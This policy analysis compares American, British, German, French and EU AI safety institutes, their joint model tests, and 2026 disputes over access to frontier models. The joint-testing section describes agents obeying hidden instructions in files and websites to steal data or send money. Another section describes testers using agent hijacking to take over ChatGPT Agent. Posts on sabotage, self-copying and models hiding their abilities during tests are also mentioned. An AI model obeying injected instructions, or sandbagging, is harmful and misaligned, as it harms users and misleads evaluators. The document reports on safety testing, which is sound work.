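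The American institute's emphasis on security is older than the Trump administration's reform. In November 2024, under President Biden, the institute began to lead a taskforce on AI and national security with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. Its subjects included nuclear security, hacking and conventional military capabilities. A NIST fact sheet from that month listed maintaining American leadership in AI as one of the taskforce's purposes. Lutnick therefore extended the institute's existing security work in 2025, but dropped most of its other work.

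### A dangerous model four weeks before release

Suppose an American company has finished a model that can break into well-defended corporate networks. It plans to release the model in the United States and Europe in four weeks, with filters it considers adequate.

| Body | Learn of the model? | Test it before release? | Publish a finding? | Delay the release? | Compel a fix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
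| US centre | Probably, from the company | If the company agrees | Yes, though its latest published assessments are of Chinese models | No | No |
| UK institute | If the company tells it | If the company agrees | Yes | No | No |
| German institute | Only from the company, partners or the press | If the company agrees; no known agreement | Yes | No | No |
| French institute | Only from the company, partners or the press | If the company agrees; no known agreement | Yes | No | No |
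| EU AI Office | Yes, the company must notify it | It can demand documents, but has no guaranteed test period | Yes, if it protects trade secrets | No, but it can restrict the model in the EU | Yes |

The company would probably tell the US government first. If the NSA's director judged the model capable enough, the company could also give federal agencies up to 30 days of early access. The American centre could run its own unclassified tests under a voluntary agreement. The centre could not stop the release, but other parts of the US government have more influence, as the June block on Claude Fable 5 and the September interruption of British access showed.

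If the White House did not object, the British institute would probably learn more about the model than any other European body. Its staff could ask the company to switch off the filters so they could measure what the model can do, and then try to break the filters. If they succeeded, they could show the company how and warn ministers and the National Cyber Security Centre. The company could still release the model on the planned day.

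The German and French institutes would depend more on others. Their best sources might be the British testers or the company itself, and they might have to wait for the release and buy access like any other customer. Even then, ANSSI could usefully test the model against the kinds of systems French companies use, and the German institute could pass a warning to factories.

The AI Office should already know that the model exists, because the company must notify the Commission. The office could ask for the company's safety results and start a dialogue about the filters. But four weeks is a short time to read the documents, find them insufficient and organise a test, and the company does not need approval to release the model. After the release, the office could order better safeguards or restrict the model in the EU.

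These powers have two practical limits. An order to withdraw the model would not remove copies that people had already downloaded. The AI Office would also have little power over the company if it kept the model out of Europe, although criminals elsewhere could still use the model to attack European hospitals.

According to the website veda.ng, the work of such bodies consists of measuring, standardising and enforcing, and only enforcing "changes a lab's week". This is too strong, because a company that learns before release that its filters don't work has good reason to repair them. It would not want its product used in the next large cyberattack. The argument is more convincing when the repair would be expensive or delay a launch, because then a company can simply disagree with the testers.

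Any of these bodies could publish a finding, but it would have to be careful about the details. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute recommends that evaluators be open about their purpose and methods but withhold material such as working jailbreaks. Following that advice here would mean telling the public that the filters had failed, but not how to get past them.

### The international network

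In the example, the British institute would probably know the most about the model, but the AI Office would have the most power to act on it, so it would matter whether they shared information. Both belong to an international network of institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

The US Commerce and State departments hosted the meeting, and the American institute became the first chair. The ten members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to TIME, Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, told them that advancing AI as quickly as possible without thinking of the consequences "isn't the smart thing to do".

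In their *Mission statement* (2024), the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes agreed to work on research, testing, guidance and including more countries. They planned to hold joint tests and share results from their own evaluations, but only "as appropriate". The statement does not oblige members to warn each other about a dangerous model, and a developer's confidentiality agreement with one institute could prevent it from warning the others.

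The network announced more than $11 million from governments and philanthropies for research on the risks of synthetic content, such as fake sexual images and impersonation. The total includes only one year of South Korea's pledge of $1.8 million a year for four years.

### What the joint tests found

The network has published three joint tests. They were mainly trials of testing methods, and the members did not use them to decide whether a particular model was safe.

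In the pilot in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore first measured 89.9 per cent correct answers, Britain 94.8 and the United States 96.4. The teams compared their code and transcripts and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and had extracted its answers differently. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2. If a law had set a threshold of 92 per cent, the model would at first have been below it in Singapore's test and above it in the other two.

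On a reading test, the American team spent extra time improving its instructions, had the model reason step by step, and got a score of 82.7 out of 100. The British team used basic instructions and got 73.3. Neither team made a mistake. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains that the right amount of such effort depends on the purpose of the test. A tester who wants to know the worst a hacker could do with a model should try hard to bring out its abilities, because a determined hacker would do the same.

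Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which covered ten languages. The network presented it in Paris in February 2025. Members translated questions about privacy, crime and other risks, another AI model graded the answers, and people who knew the languages checked the grades. They found errors that the automated results did not show, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) also reports that using Inspect as a common tool saved time in the hacking tests.

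By July 2025 the network had moved on to testing AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in nine languages that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file or website contained a hidden instruction to steal data or send money to a stranger. A third group contained traps, such as a request to post a batch of tweets, one of which included a password.

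On average across the languages, the larger agent behaved safely in about 46 per cent of tasks and the smaller one in about 23 per cent. Some categories had reached about 99 per cent in the previous exercise, which used ordinary conversations, but the models and tasks were different, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or, in some cases, by being unable to use a tool, so the low scores partly reflect failures that weren't dangerous.

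AI judges were unreliable substitutes for human reviewers. The two judges disagreed with the reviewers in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases and were usually more lenient. When an agent was told to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, both judged the task harmless. This is a problem for small institutes, which would save a lot of work if they could trust automated grading.

Britain, Australia and the AI Office ran the hacking part of the exercise. Doubling the limit on how much text the agents could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. UK AISI has since found that higher limits affect its measurements of agents, so the early result probably reflects the weaker models used then. The testers also found faults in their own test machines in 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks that the agents failed. UK AISI's *International joint testing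 exercise* warns that these faults may have made the agents look less capable than they were.

The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) lists the AI Office as one of the three members that ran the hacking evaluations. The office gained this practice alongside institutes with no powers, a year before it could use its own power to order evaluations.

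### From safety to measurement

The United States led the pilot but was not among the nine participants in the third exercise. The hacking testers still used software the American centre had written, and the centre hosted the network's next meeting, in San Diego in December 2025. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* therefore goes too far in describing the US absence as a withdrawal from joint testing that made the network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal". However, NIST (2026) said after the meeting that the centre would use the network's discussions to advocate for US interests as well as for good measurement.

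In San Diego, the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* quotes AI minister Kanishka Narayan as saying trust should be "the foundation of progress", and links that trust to adoption, jobs and business growth.

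The network's new name drops the word "safety", as Britain and the United States had already done at home. Its founders wanted to study AI's risks and suggest solutions, but its aims are now mostly about measurement. The narrower purpose may have made it easier for the Americans to stay, since a government that dislikes foreign AI rules can still want accurate tests. It also fits the network's earlier work, because all three joint tests were about methods.

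The members of the network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, met again in Seoul in July 2026, when they completed their first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It gives guidance on the three things that had gone wrong in the pilot: choosing benchmarks, recording settings so that others can compare results, and bringing out a model's full abilities. The guide is meant for independent evaluators as well as governments. The network plans to focus on agents next.

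### Germany's place in the network

Germany was not among the ten members that UK AISI listed in July 2026. Pralle and colleagues infer from Germany's joint statements with Britain and France that the German institute is meant to join. For now, Germany has an indirect link through the AI Office, which represents the EU.

It has also made arrangements with individual countries. On 17 July 2026, France and Germany announced a partnership on AI safety and development to complement the work of the EU and the United Nations, according to MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026). INESIA and the German institute will cooperate with the two countries' ministries, according to Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security* (2026). This could give the German institute some practical help from a partner that also relies on existing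 agencies, before the institute joins the network.

Some German researchers were cooperating with foreign institutes before Germany had one. *Overcoming borders for safe AI* (2025), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes a project to connect DLR's tools for checking data quality with the Japanese institute's evaluation tools. DLR's Institute for AI Safety and Security is easy to confuse with the German government's new body, but it is a separate research institute.

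Germany's digital ministry has a more ambitious goal than shared testing methods. In September 2026 it said effective international oversight of AI would have to include the United States and China, and that it would raise the matter in the G7, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Almanya yapay zeka denetimine ABD ve Çin'in katılmasını istedi*. Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI* reports that the G7's digital ministers had planned discussions with members of the network. But China belongs to neither the G7 nor the network, and the network has no oversight powers.

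## Did European governments follow the American or the British model?

European governments looked mainly to Britain when designing their AI safety institutes, and there is little sign that they built them as counterparts to the American institute. Britain had no American institute to copy, because its taskforce was already at work when Britain and the United States announced their institutes in the same week of November 2023. The United States matters to European testers because the leading Western models are American, and in 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to them at least twice.

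### What Germans said about the two models

On 9 June 2026, the day after Germany's decision, DPA reported that Wildberger wanted a body "modelled on the British institute". DPA was paraphrasing, so the phrase may be the reporter's and not the minister's. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* also named Britain as the model but attributed this to the industry association Bitkom, which had only recommended the British design. That is weaker evidence of what ministers intended. Pralle and colleagues write more cautiously that the initiative "draws inspiration from institutions like the UK AI Security Institute".

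There is less direct evidence of the German government's intentions than the headlines suggested, but all three accounts mention Britain and none mentions the United States. Germany had become much keener since 2023, when it was only "interestedly taking notice" of the British plan.

Bitkom gave the fullest account of what to copy, and it took the British institute as its model. It wanted the German institute to work like a high-performance technology start-up inside government, able to hire people and obtain computing power quickly. It also wanted the institute to do research good enough for the leading AI conferences, as the British one does. Bitkom saw the American centre as a partner for testing, and wanted the German institute to join the evaluation work that the British and American institutes had already established.

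The French case is less clear. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan, and write that Britain often helped to set them up, but they don't specify which ones. INESIA resembles the American centre in one respect, since one of its four members, LNE, is a measurement laboratory like NIST. But LNE already had long experience with AI systems, so the French government had a good reason to include it regardless of the American example.

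### Structure, capacity and language

A government can follow another by copying the structure of its institute, trying to match its capacity or adopting its language about innovation, and the evidence differs for each.

Germany has copied little of the British structure so far. Its institute gives advice and has no regulatory powers, but this is true of both the British institute and the American centre. The British institute stands out for its large, relatively well-paid team, whereas the German institute, like the French one, borrows its experts.

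In June, Bitkom said that Germany was drawing level with Britain, the United States and France. This was premature in terms of capacity, because the German institute had no site or budget. The statement does suggest that Bitkom wanted Germany to catch up with several countries, including the US. But when Bitkom put a figure on this, it chose the British budget, which is far larger than the American centre's.

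European governments were linking AI safety to innovation before innovation became part of the American institute's mission. In October 2023, Sunak promised that safe AI would bring jobs and investment. In May 2024, the governments meeting in Seoul, including those of Germany and France, linked safety to innovation. Commerce Secretary Lutnick gave the American centre its duty to enhance American innovation in June 2025. Britain also dropped "safety" from its institute's name almost four months before the United States did.

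American politics could still have influenced that British decision, since Kyle announced the new name three days after Vance's speech in Paris. He almost certainly began arranging the new crime team and defence partnership before the speech, but he may have planned them with the Trump administration in mind. However, no European institute has a task like the American centre's duty to resist foreign regulation.

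### Agreements between governments

Britain and the United States signed a memorandum on 1 April 2024 under which their institutes planned to align their testing methods, carry out at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model and explore staff exchanges. In September 2025, during Trump's state visit, the two governments signed a wider Technology Prosperity Deal, which also covered cooperation between the institutes on measurement and standards. The United States suspended work on that deal in December 2025 because of trade disputes. Neither agreement gave Britain a right to see American companies' models.

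The published record suggests that Germany's institute has closer official ties with Britain and France than with the United States. Germany has issued joint statements with both countries, in addition to its July 2026 partnership with France. Pralle and colleagues do not name the American centre among the partners the German institute was already holding exchanges with in early August, but their list is not exhaustive.

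These ties could help Germany learn how to test models, but they do not give it access to them. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the British institute was able to assess it, while the German government initially had no access. The BSI, Germany's cybersecurity authority, was in contact with Anthropic, so it did not rely entirely on its British counterparts.

### How the EU got access to Mythos

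Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to organisations it chose, under a programme named Project Glasswing. At first, most of them were American. The programme later grew to roughly 200 organisations, including NATO.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was not among the early users of Anthropic's Mythos. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups urged the Commission to secure access for the agency. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. OpenAI was quicker to cooperate, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier warned that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed.

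Anthropic and the Commission met in San Francisco on 29 May, and Anthropic then offered ENISA access to Mythos. The two sides still had to agree on the conditions. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, the EU first had to set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards. heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* relayed a report that they were also discussing how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model. That concern was reasonable, because officials who asked Mythos to look for flaws in a government network might reveal those flaws to a foreign company.

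The US government intervened before they had finished. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, traces the order partly to a disagreement over whether a jailbreak was a serious security flaw.

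*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some organisations, including the industrial security company Dragos and the network company Cisco, kept access to the older Mythos Preview, but that ENISA was cut off. However, an ENISA official had said earlier in June that the agency had no active access, so it probably lost an offer of access rather than a tool its staff were already using.

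The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity to it. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose them.

Fable 5 went back on general sale. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The British institute must have been an exception, because it was running Mythos 5 in its July experiment.

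ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, for defensive use only. The Commission confirmed this on 10 September, 104 days after the San Francisco meeting. The export order was in force for only 18 of those days, so it cannot explain the whole delay, although the American limits on Mythos 5 may have outlasted the order. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that OpenAI had meanwhile given ENISA GPT-5.6-Cyber and then GPT-6 Astra.

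The AI Office's new powers may have helped, since they began on 2 August and Anthropic gave ENISA access less than six weeks later. But The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported that the Commission had not said whether pressure led to the agreement. Nor had anyone disclosed which configuration of the model ENISA was testing, which matters because a version with stronger safeguards could appear less dangerous.

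### Britain loses its early look

Britain's position worsened while ENISA's improved. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to the British institute. The Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations got access, and that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies. ENISA did not have Mythos 5.1 either.

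Anthropic gave no public reason, so it is uncertain whether the US government was involved. The Cabinet Office avoided criticising the company. In IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a spokesperson said the institute had just tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

The government's role was clearer later that month. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cited a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep the models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. A senior US official said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". But the British had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so if the official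 was right, either American agencies had finished reviewing that model unusually early or the White House had not applied the policy strictly.

The new models were already on sale, so the institute could presumably have tested them as an ordinary customer. But the companies' filters would have been on, and the best time to fix a problem would have passed.

The administration then reversed the request, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cited a Telegraph report of 11 October. American developers could again give Britain early access without displeasing the White House.

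| Model (2026) | Access for European testers | Who limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | British institute tested it; German government had no access at first | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | British institute was running it in July; ENISA from September | Anthropic and the US Commerce Department |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September) | Not given to the British institute before release; ENISA had no access in September | Anthropic, for reasons it did not publish |
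| GPT-6 Astra (3 September) | British institute before release; ENISA within about a week of release | No reported limit |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (22 September) | Withheld from the British institute before release | The companies, at the White House's request |

The White House may also have helped decide which companies could use the most capable models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed a CNBC report in July that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for their lists of partners. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said participation was voluntary. The June order was not voluntary, however, so a company would have been unwise to treat a later request as optional.

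### The case for joining American tests

No European institute can match the American centre's relationships with AI companies. By May 2026 the centre had added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to those with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). German testers who worked with the centre might learn about models from all five companies without negotiating with each, though the companies would have to agree to any sharing of confidential results.

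American agencies are also likely to see new models first. Under Trump's June order, developers can give the US government a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. If the government used all 30 days and the company released the model a week later, a European institute outside the American process would have seven days for its own tests. Joint testing with the American agencies could give it more time.

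There is also a diplomatic argument for having Americans help run the tests. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London policy organisation, thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* explains that, in that case, a British-led network that needs early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. American involvement would make the tests harder to see that way.

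European governments may still have reason to join the American centre despite its recent troubles, including the lack of a permanent head. Its budget is small, and they could offer it staff and expertise. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said the British institute had more overall capacity than the American centre. The centre is also publishing less about particular models, so a partnership may be one of the few ways for Europeans to see its findings.

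But the same troubles make it a risky partner. In June, Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time* cited a Wall Street Journal report that the centre would keep evaluating models internally but might not be able to share the findings with the public. The centre might be similarly limited in what it could tell a foreign government.

The centre also does not control access. Its parent department, Commerce, imposed the June restrictions, and a White House office made the September request. Good relations between British and American testers could not prevent either. The British institute lost early access for more than two weeks despite Britain's formal agreements with the United States and strong record of useful tests.

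### The case for separate European capacity

On 7 May, before any of the American restrictions, the German AI association argued in a letter to policymakers that depending on countries outside the EU for security-critical models was strategically unacceptable (Rothe, Abbou and colleagues, 2026, *Europäische KI-Cybersouveränität*). It wanted a national taskforce of experts from industry, research and the security agencies to analyse advanced models and develop ways to detect and stop attacks that use them. It also wanted public money for research on breaking AI models' safeguards.

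The association represents more than 600 AI companies, some of which might expect to receive that money. It complained in its letter that Europe had no reliable picture of what Mythos could do, yet its main evidence of the danger was the British institute's evaluation. Germany could learn a good deal from another country's testers, but it could not choose what they tested, and they did not examine the systems that German hospitals and town halls use.

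The June order strengthened the argument. Some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to shut off access a "kill switch" and said the EU had to secure its own sovereignty in AI. Wildberger wanted European frontier models for similar reasons. Such models would protect European customers from an American order, but they would take a lot of money and time to build. Even with them, a German institute would still need access to the newest American model to find out what a criminal could do with it.

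Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wanted governments to make independent testing mandatory. He said an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". The EU has come closest to his proposal because the AI Office can demand access to models, but The Next Web reported that the team that began enforcement in August had only 36 people. The Commission and ENISA are working on a plan for structured access to advanced models. They and the Commission's Joint Research Centre intend to have a secure testing platform ready by the end of 2026.

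Such a platform would be useful whichever policy Europeans prefer. If Washington allows early access to American models, European testers could start at once and would have more to offer the Americans in a joint test. If it does not, they could test those models after release, along with the Chinese and European models that anyone can download. Employing skilled testers would also cost much less than building a European frontier model, and Europe would need them to check that model too.

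## Does an innovation mandate weaken safety work?

An innovation mandate seems to affect which findings an institute publishes more than how well it tests. The American centre has had to support the AI industry since June 2025, and it has since found a serious flaw in an OpenAI product. But all five model assessments on its news list since then are of Chinese models. Britain's institute, which has no economic mandate, has continued to publish unflattering results about American models.

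### The case for doing both

Supporters expect businesses to adopt AI sooner if somebody independent has tested it. British ministers and MPs have argued this for years. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, made a similar argument in a letter to the White House on 30 June 2026, after reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. In the letter, reproduced in the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he treated innovation as a reason to publish more. He argued that open results help the people who develop models and benchmarks, and that the centre's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

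Supporters also think companies will cooperate more readily with a body that wants them to succeed. The centre had agreements with two developers before its 2025 reform and with five by May 2026. It renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect its new instructions, according to Axios. However, Britain's AISI has arrangements with four of the same five companies and no duty to promote any of them. In its review of 2025, AISI said developers kept working with it because its evaluations were "rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real‑world risk". AISI has reason to praise its own work, but skilled testing does benefit developers more than a tester's goodwill.

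Secure AI also has economic value, since cyberattacks are expensive. This is a good reason to fund testing but a weaker reason to combine safety and innovation in one mandate, because testing protects a hospital from cyberattacks equally well whether or not the testers also aim to promote growth.

The argument that an innovation mandate helps an institute survive is harder to dismiss. In February 2025, when reported job cuts threatened the American institute, Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Fortune (2025) that eliminating it "would do nothing to make U.S. AI companies more competitive". Four months later it was still open, with "innovation" in its name. The new mission may well have saved it, because the administration had little sympathy for the old one.

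The centre's economic task has not brought it a large budget, which is still $10 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would authorise $100 million, but its sponsors had not introduced it. In late June, lawmakers tried to add some of the extra money to another bill, but a procedural rule stopped them. The British institute, which has no economic task, has several times the centre's budget and a promise of more.

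### The case against

Critics of the American centre fear that a body promoting an industry will be slow to publish bad news about it. Wählisch has a similar worry about Germany's institute, especially since the institute will depend on companies for access.

Supporters can rightly reply that every institute without legal powers depends on companies' goodwill, whatever its mission. The British institute has published embarrassing findings about Anthropic and OpenAI despite this dependence. But an economic duty gives an institute a second reason to be gentle. For example, if a bad result would hurt an American company's exports, an official at the centre could delay it and claim to be following the centre's mission.

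Another objection is that an innovation mandate takes experts' time away from safety work. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed the centre's five focus areas. The first two were supporting the spread and adoption of AI throughout the American economy and shaping conditions abroad so that more people would use American AI. The others were tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. Some of this work overlaps with testing. But such a small institute can't employ many specialists, and any who study adoption in Brazil have less time to try to break a model's safeguards.

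A larger institute can take on more kinds of work. In February 2026 the British institute published a pilot study with the government's Future of Work Unit on how much AI raises workers' productivity at common tasks. This is close to the "opportunities" work that Germany has in mind, and there is no sign that the study delayed the institute's safety research.

Wählisch's broadest concern is that each new government can redirect an institute. He accepts that decisions about acceptable risks are political, but thinks scientific findings should not depend on whether they suit the ministry in charge. Limiting a mandate to safety does not prevent a government from redirecting an institute either. The American institute had such a mandate, and Lutnick replaced it through an announcement.

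Even a fixed mandate leaves officials a lot of discretion. The centre's mission did not change when the administration expanded testing in May 2026, which Axios described as a sharp change from putting rapid innovation first. It was still the same five weeks later, by which time officials had reportedly told the centre to pause its public reports.

### What the institutes published

A simple way to test these arguments is to compare what the two institutes published before and after their 2025 renamings. UK AISI's blog page, *Updates on AISI's work*, lists 25 posts from before 14 February 2025 and 72 from then until 26 October 2026. NIST's list for the American institute has no dates, but the names and events it mentions show that three items are from before June 2025 and 16 are from after it. Two more could be from either period.

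The table counts a result for a model only if the title or summary names the model and describes how it performed or behaved.

| | UK before | UK after | US before | US after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items listed | 25 | 72 | 3 | 16 |
| Items with results for named American models | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Items with results for named Chinese models | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

The totals are a poor measure of effort because they leave out most technical papers and count a staff announcement the same as a year's research. The older part of the American list also looks incomplete, since it shows one joint pre-release evaluation with Britain while the British list shows two, of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* also had four posts, all on testing methods, at least one of which is also in the main list.

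The British institute published about two blog posts a month before it was renamed and three and a half afterwards, probably because its staff was growing. Before the renaming, one post was mainly about loss of control or ways to prevent it. Afterwards, about 17 were, on subjects such as sabotage, self-copying and models that hide their abilities during tests. No title or summary from either period mentions bias, so the blog offers little evidence that removing bias from the institute's remit ended work already under way.

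The American change is more striking. Before the reform, the institute published results for American models. Afterwards it published results only for Chinese models, using American ones as a comparison. It also published one item about its cooperation with American developers. The June 2026 pause cannot explain the whole pattern, because the list also has no assessment of an American model from the year before the pause.

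The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates Chinese models partly because Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 requires it to study Chinese frontier models and publish evaluations of them. NIST presented the centre's first DeepSeek evaluation as a response to that plan. Staff compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and reported that the DeepSeek models had security weaknesses and gave censored answers.

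Those findings may be accurate, and a company choosing a model to write its software should know about DeepSeek's weaknesses. But it would also want to know about the weaknesses of the American alternatives, and the centre has published much less about those. The competitive aim therefore influences what information the centre makes public, even if nobody changes any results.

A more innocent explanation is that the centre's agreements with American developers may require confidentiality. But the British institute also has voluntary agreements, and it published five posts with results for American models after it was renamed, so the companies evidently accept some publicity.

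The centre still publishes some of its research, although an Associated Press article carried by ABC News suggested it had stopped altogether. Its list of publications includes an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August, and in July it assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with Britain. According to NIST, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyber exploits or carry out offensive operations during the tests.

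### A repaired product and a pause

The clearest case of a finding that changed a product came after the American centre received its innovation duty. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025) reported that the American testers had found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can carry out tasks online for its user. OpenAI's engineers first thought the flaws were "useless" to an attacker because of other protections.

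The testers then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker corrupts the information an agent uses to decide what to do. CyberScoop reports that this let them take over another user's agent about half the time. If the agent had been logged in to somebody's email, the attacker might have been able to read their messages. OpenAI fixed the flaws.

Between May and August 2025, the British institute also helped OpenAI test and improve the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI gave the institute's staff prototypes of safeguards that were not yet public, and versions of the models without the usual protections.

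So a centre with an economic duty can still do good safety work, at least when the developer also wants the problem fixed. OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix a flaw that could drive customers away. The case is weaker evidence of what happens when a finding would delay a major release or lose a company a large contract.

The June 2026 pause is the most obvious candidate for a case where other aims kept safety findings from being published. Officials imposed it while the government was carrying out Trump's new order on AI. Gizmodo described a fight inside the White House at the time over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see. The Wall Street Journal's headline, cited in *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), linked the pause to growing national security concerns. Secrecy about hacking and rivalry between agencies are enough to explain the pause, though an economic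 motive may also have played a part.

The economic explanation fits a second complaint even less well. In a letter to Lutnick on 13 August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The AI Action Plan had specifically asked for these results. Not publishing them did not obviously help American companies, which gain when a Chinese rival looks bad.

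Khanna also asked why the centre had removed documents about its testing agreements with technology companies, and why it had reportedly been blocked from publishing assessments. Politicians from both parties objected to the new secrecy within seven weeks of each other, and both cited competition with China. A competitive aim can therefore also give politicians a reason to demand publication.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

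Older agencies offer more evidence because historians have been able to read their files. From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote civilian nuclear power and regulate its safety. In 1957 it published a study estimating that the worst reactor accident experts could imagine would kill up to 3,400 people. By the mid-1960s companies wanted to build much larger reactors, and the commission asked Brookhaven National Laboratory to update the study. The new worst-case estimate was about 45,000 deaths.

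The commission did not publish the update. Officials and the industry worried about how the public would react while the commission was trying to get utilities to build plants. They also objected on scientific grounds that the figure did not measure how unlikely such an accident was. But the commission could have published the estimate with that warning. It released the documents only in 1973, under pressure from critics of nuclear power. Congress split the commission the following year, giving safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to another agency.

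This is a documented case of a promotional aim keeping a safety finding from the public, but the comparison with AI institutes is limited. The Atomic Energy Commission licensed reactors, so excessive optimism could lead directly to an unsafe plant. An AI institute has no power to approve models, so a developer can release one whatever the testers think. A bias towards industry would therefore cause harm through what the institute tells ministers and the public. That harm could still be serious, because such an institute offers little besides information.

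Separating promotion from regulation has not always worked well either. Congress removed the promotion of aviation from the Federal Aviation Administration's duties in 1996, after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people. The agency still left much of the safety work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees, and two crashes of the plane in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A regulator with no duty to promote an industry can still depend too heavily on its companies. British testers have a similar problem because they rely on developers for access to models.

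A regulator concerned only with safety can also be too cautious. In 2024, after years of complaints about slow licensing, the US Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its mission so that it would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. The risk of excessive caution is a reasonable argument for making a regulator consider a technology's benefits, but it hardly applies to AI institutes that have no power to delay a product.

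The Pentagon's weapons-testing office is a closer match. It evaluates weapons for a department that wants to use them, and its influence comes mainly from its reports. After Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about how well the Bradley Fighting Vehicle performed, Congress gave the office responsibility in 1986 for live-fire tests, in which testers shoot at a vehicle to see whether the crew would survive.

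Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since proposed $300 million in cuts to the office, and that the department then stopped publishing the office's reports. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned in June 2026 that the department's drive to field new weapons would outpace the testers' ability to catch problems. Like the American AI centre, the weapons testers can keep working while the public learns less about their findings.

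### What would protect an institute?

Wählisch wants Germany's institute to have transparent research priorities, stable funding, freedom to publish and a set procedure for acting on its findings. Stable funding would help an institute keep specialists who might otherwise leave after each election, and Parliament or Congress could provide it by approving several years' money at once. But a legal basis only makes interference harder and doesn't rule it out. Hegseth proposed cutting the weapons testers' budget even though they had a basis in law. Stable funding also would not stop a minister from holding back a report.

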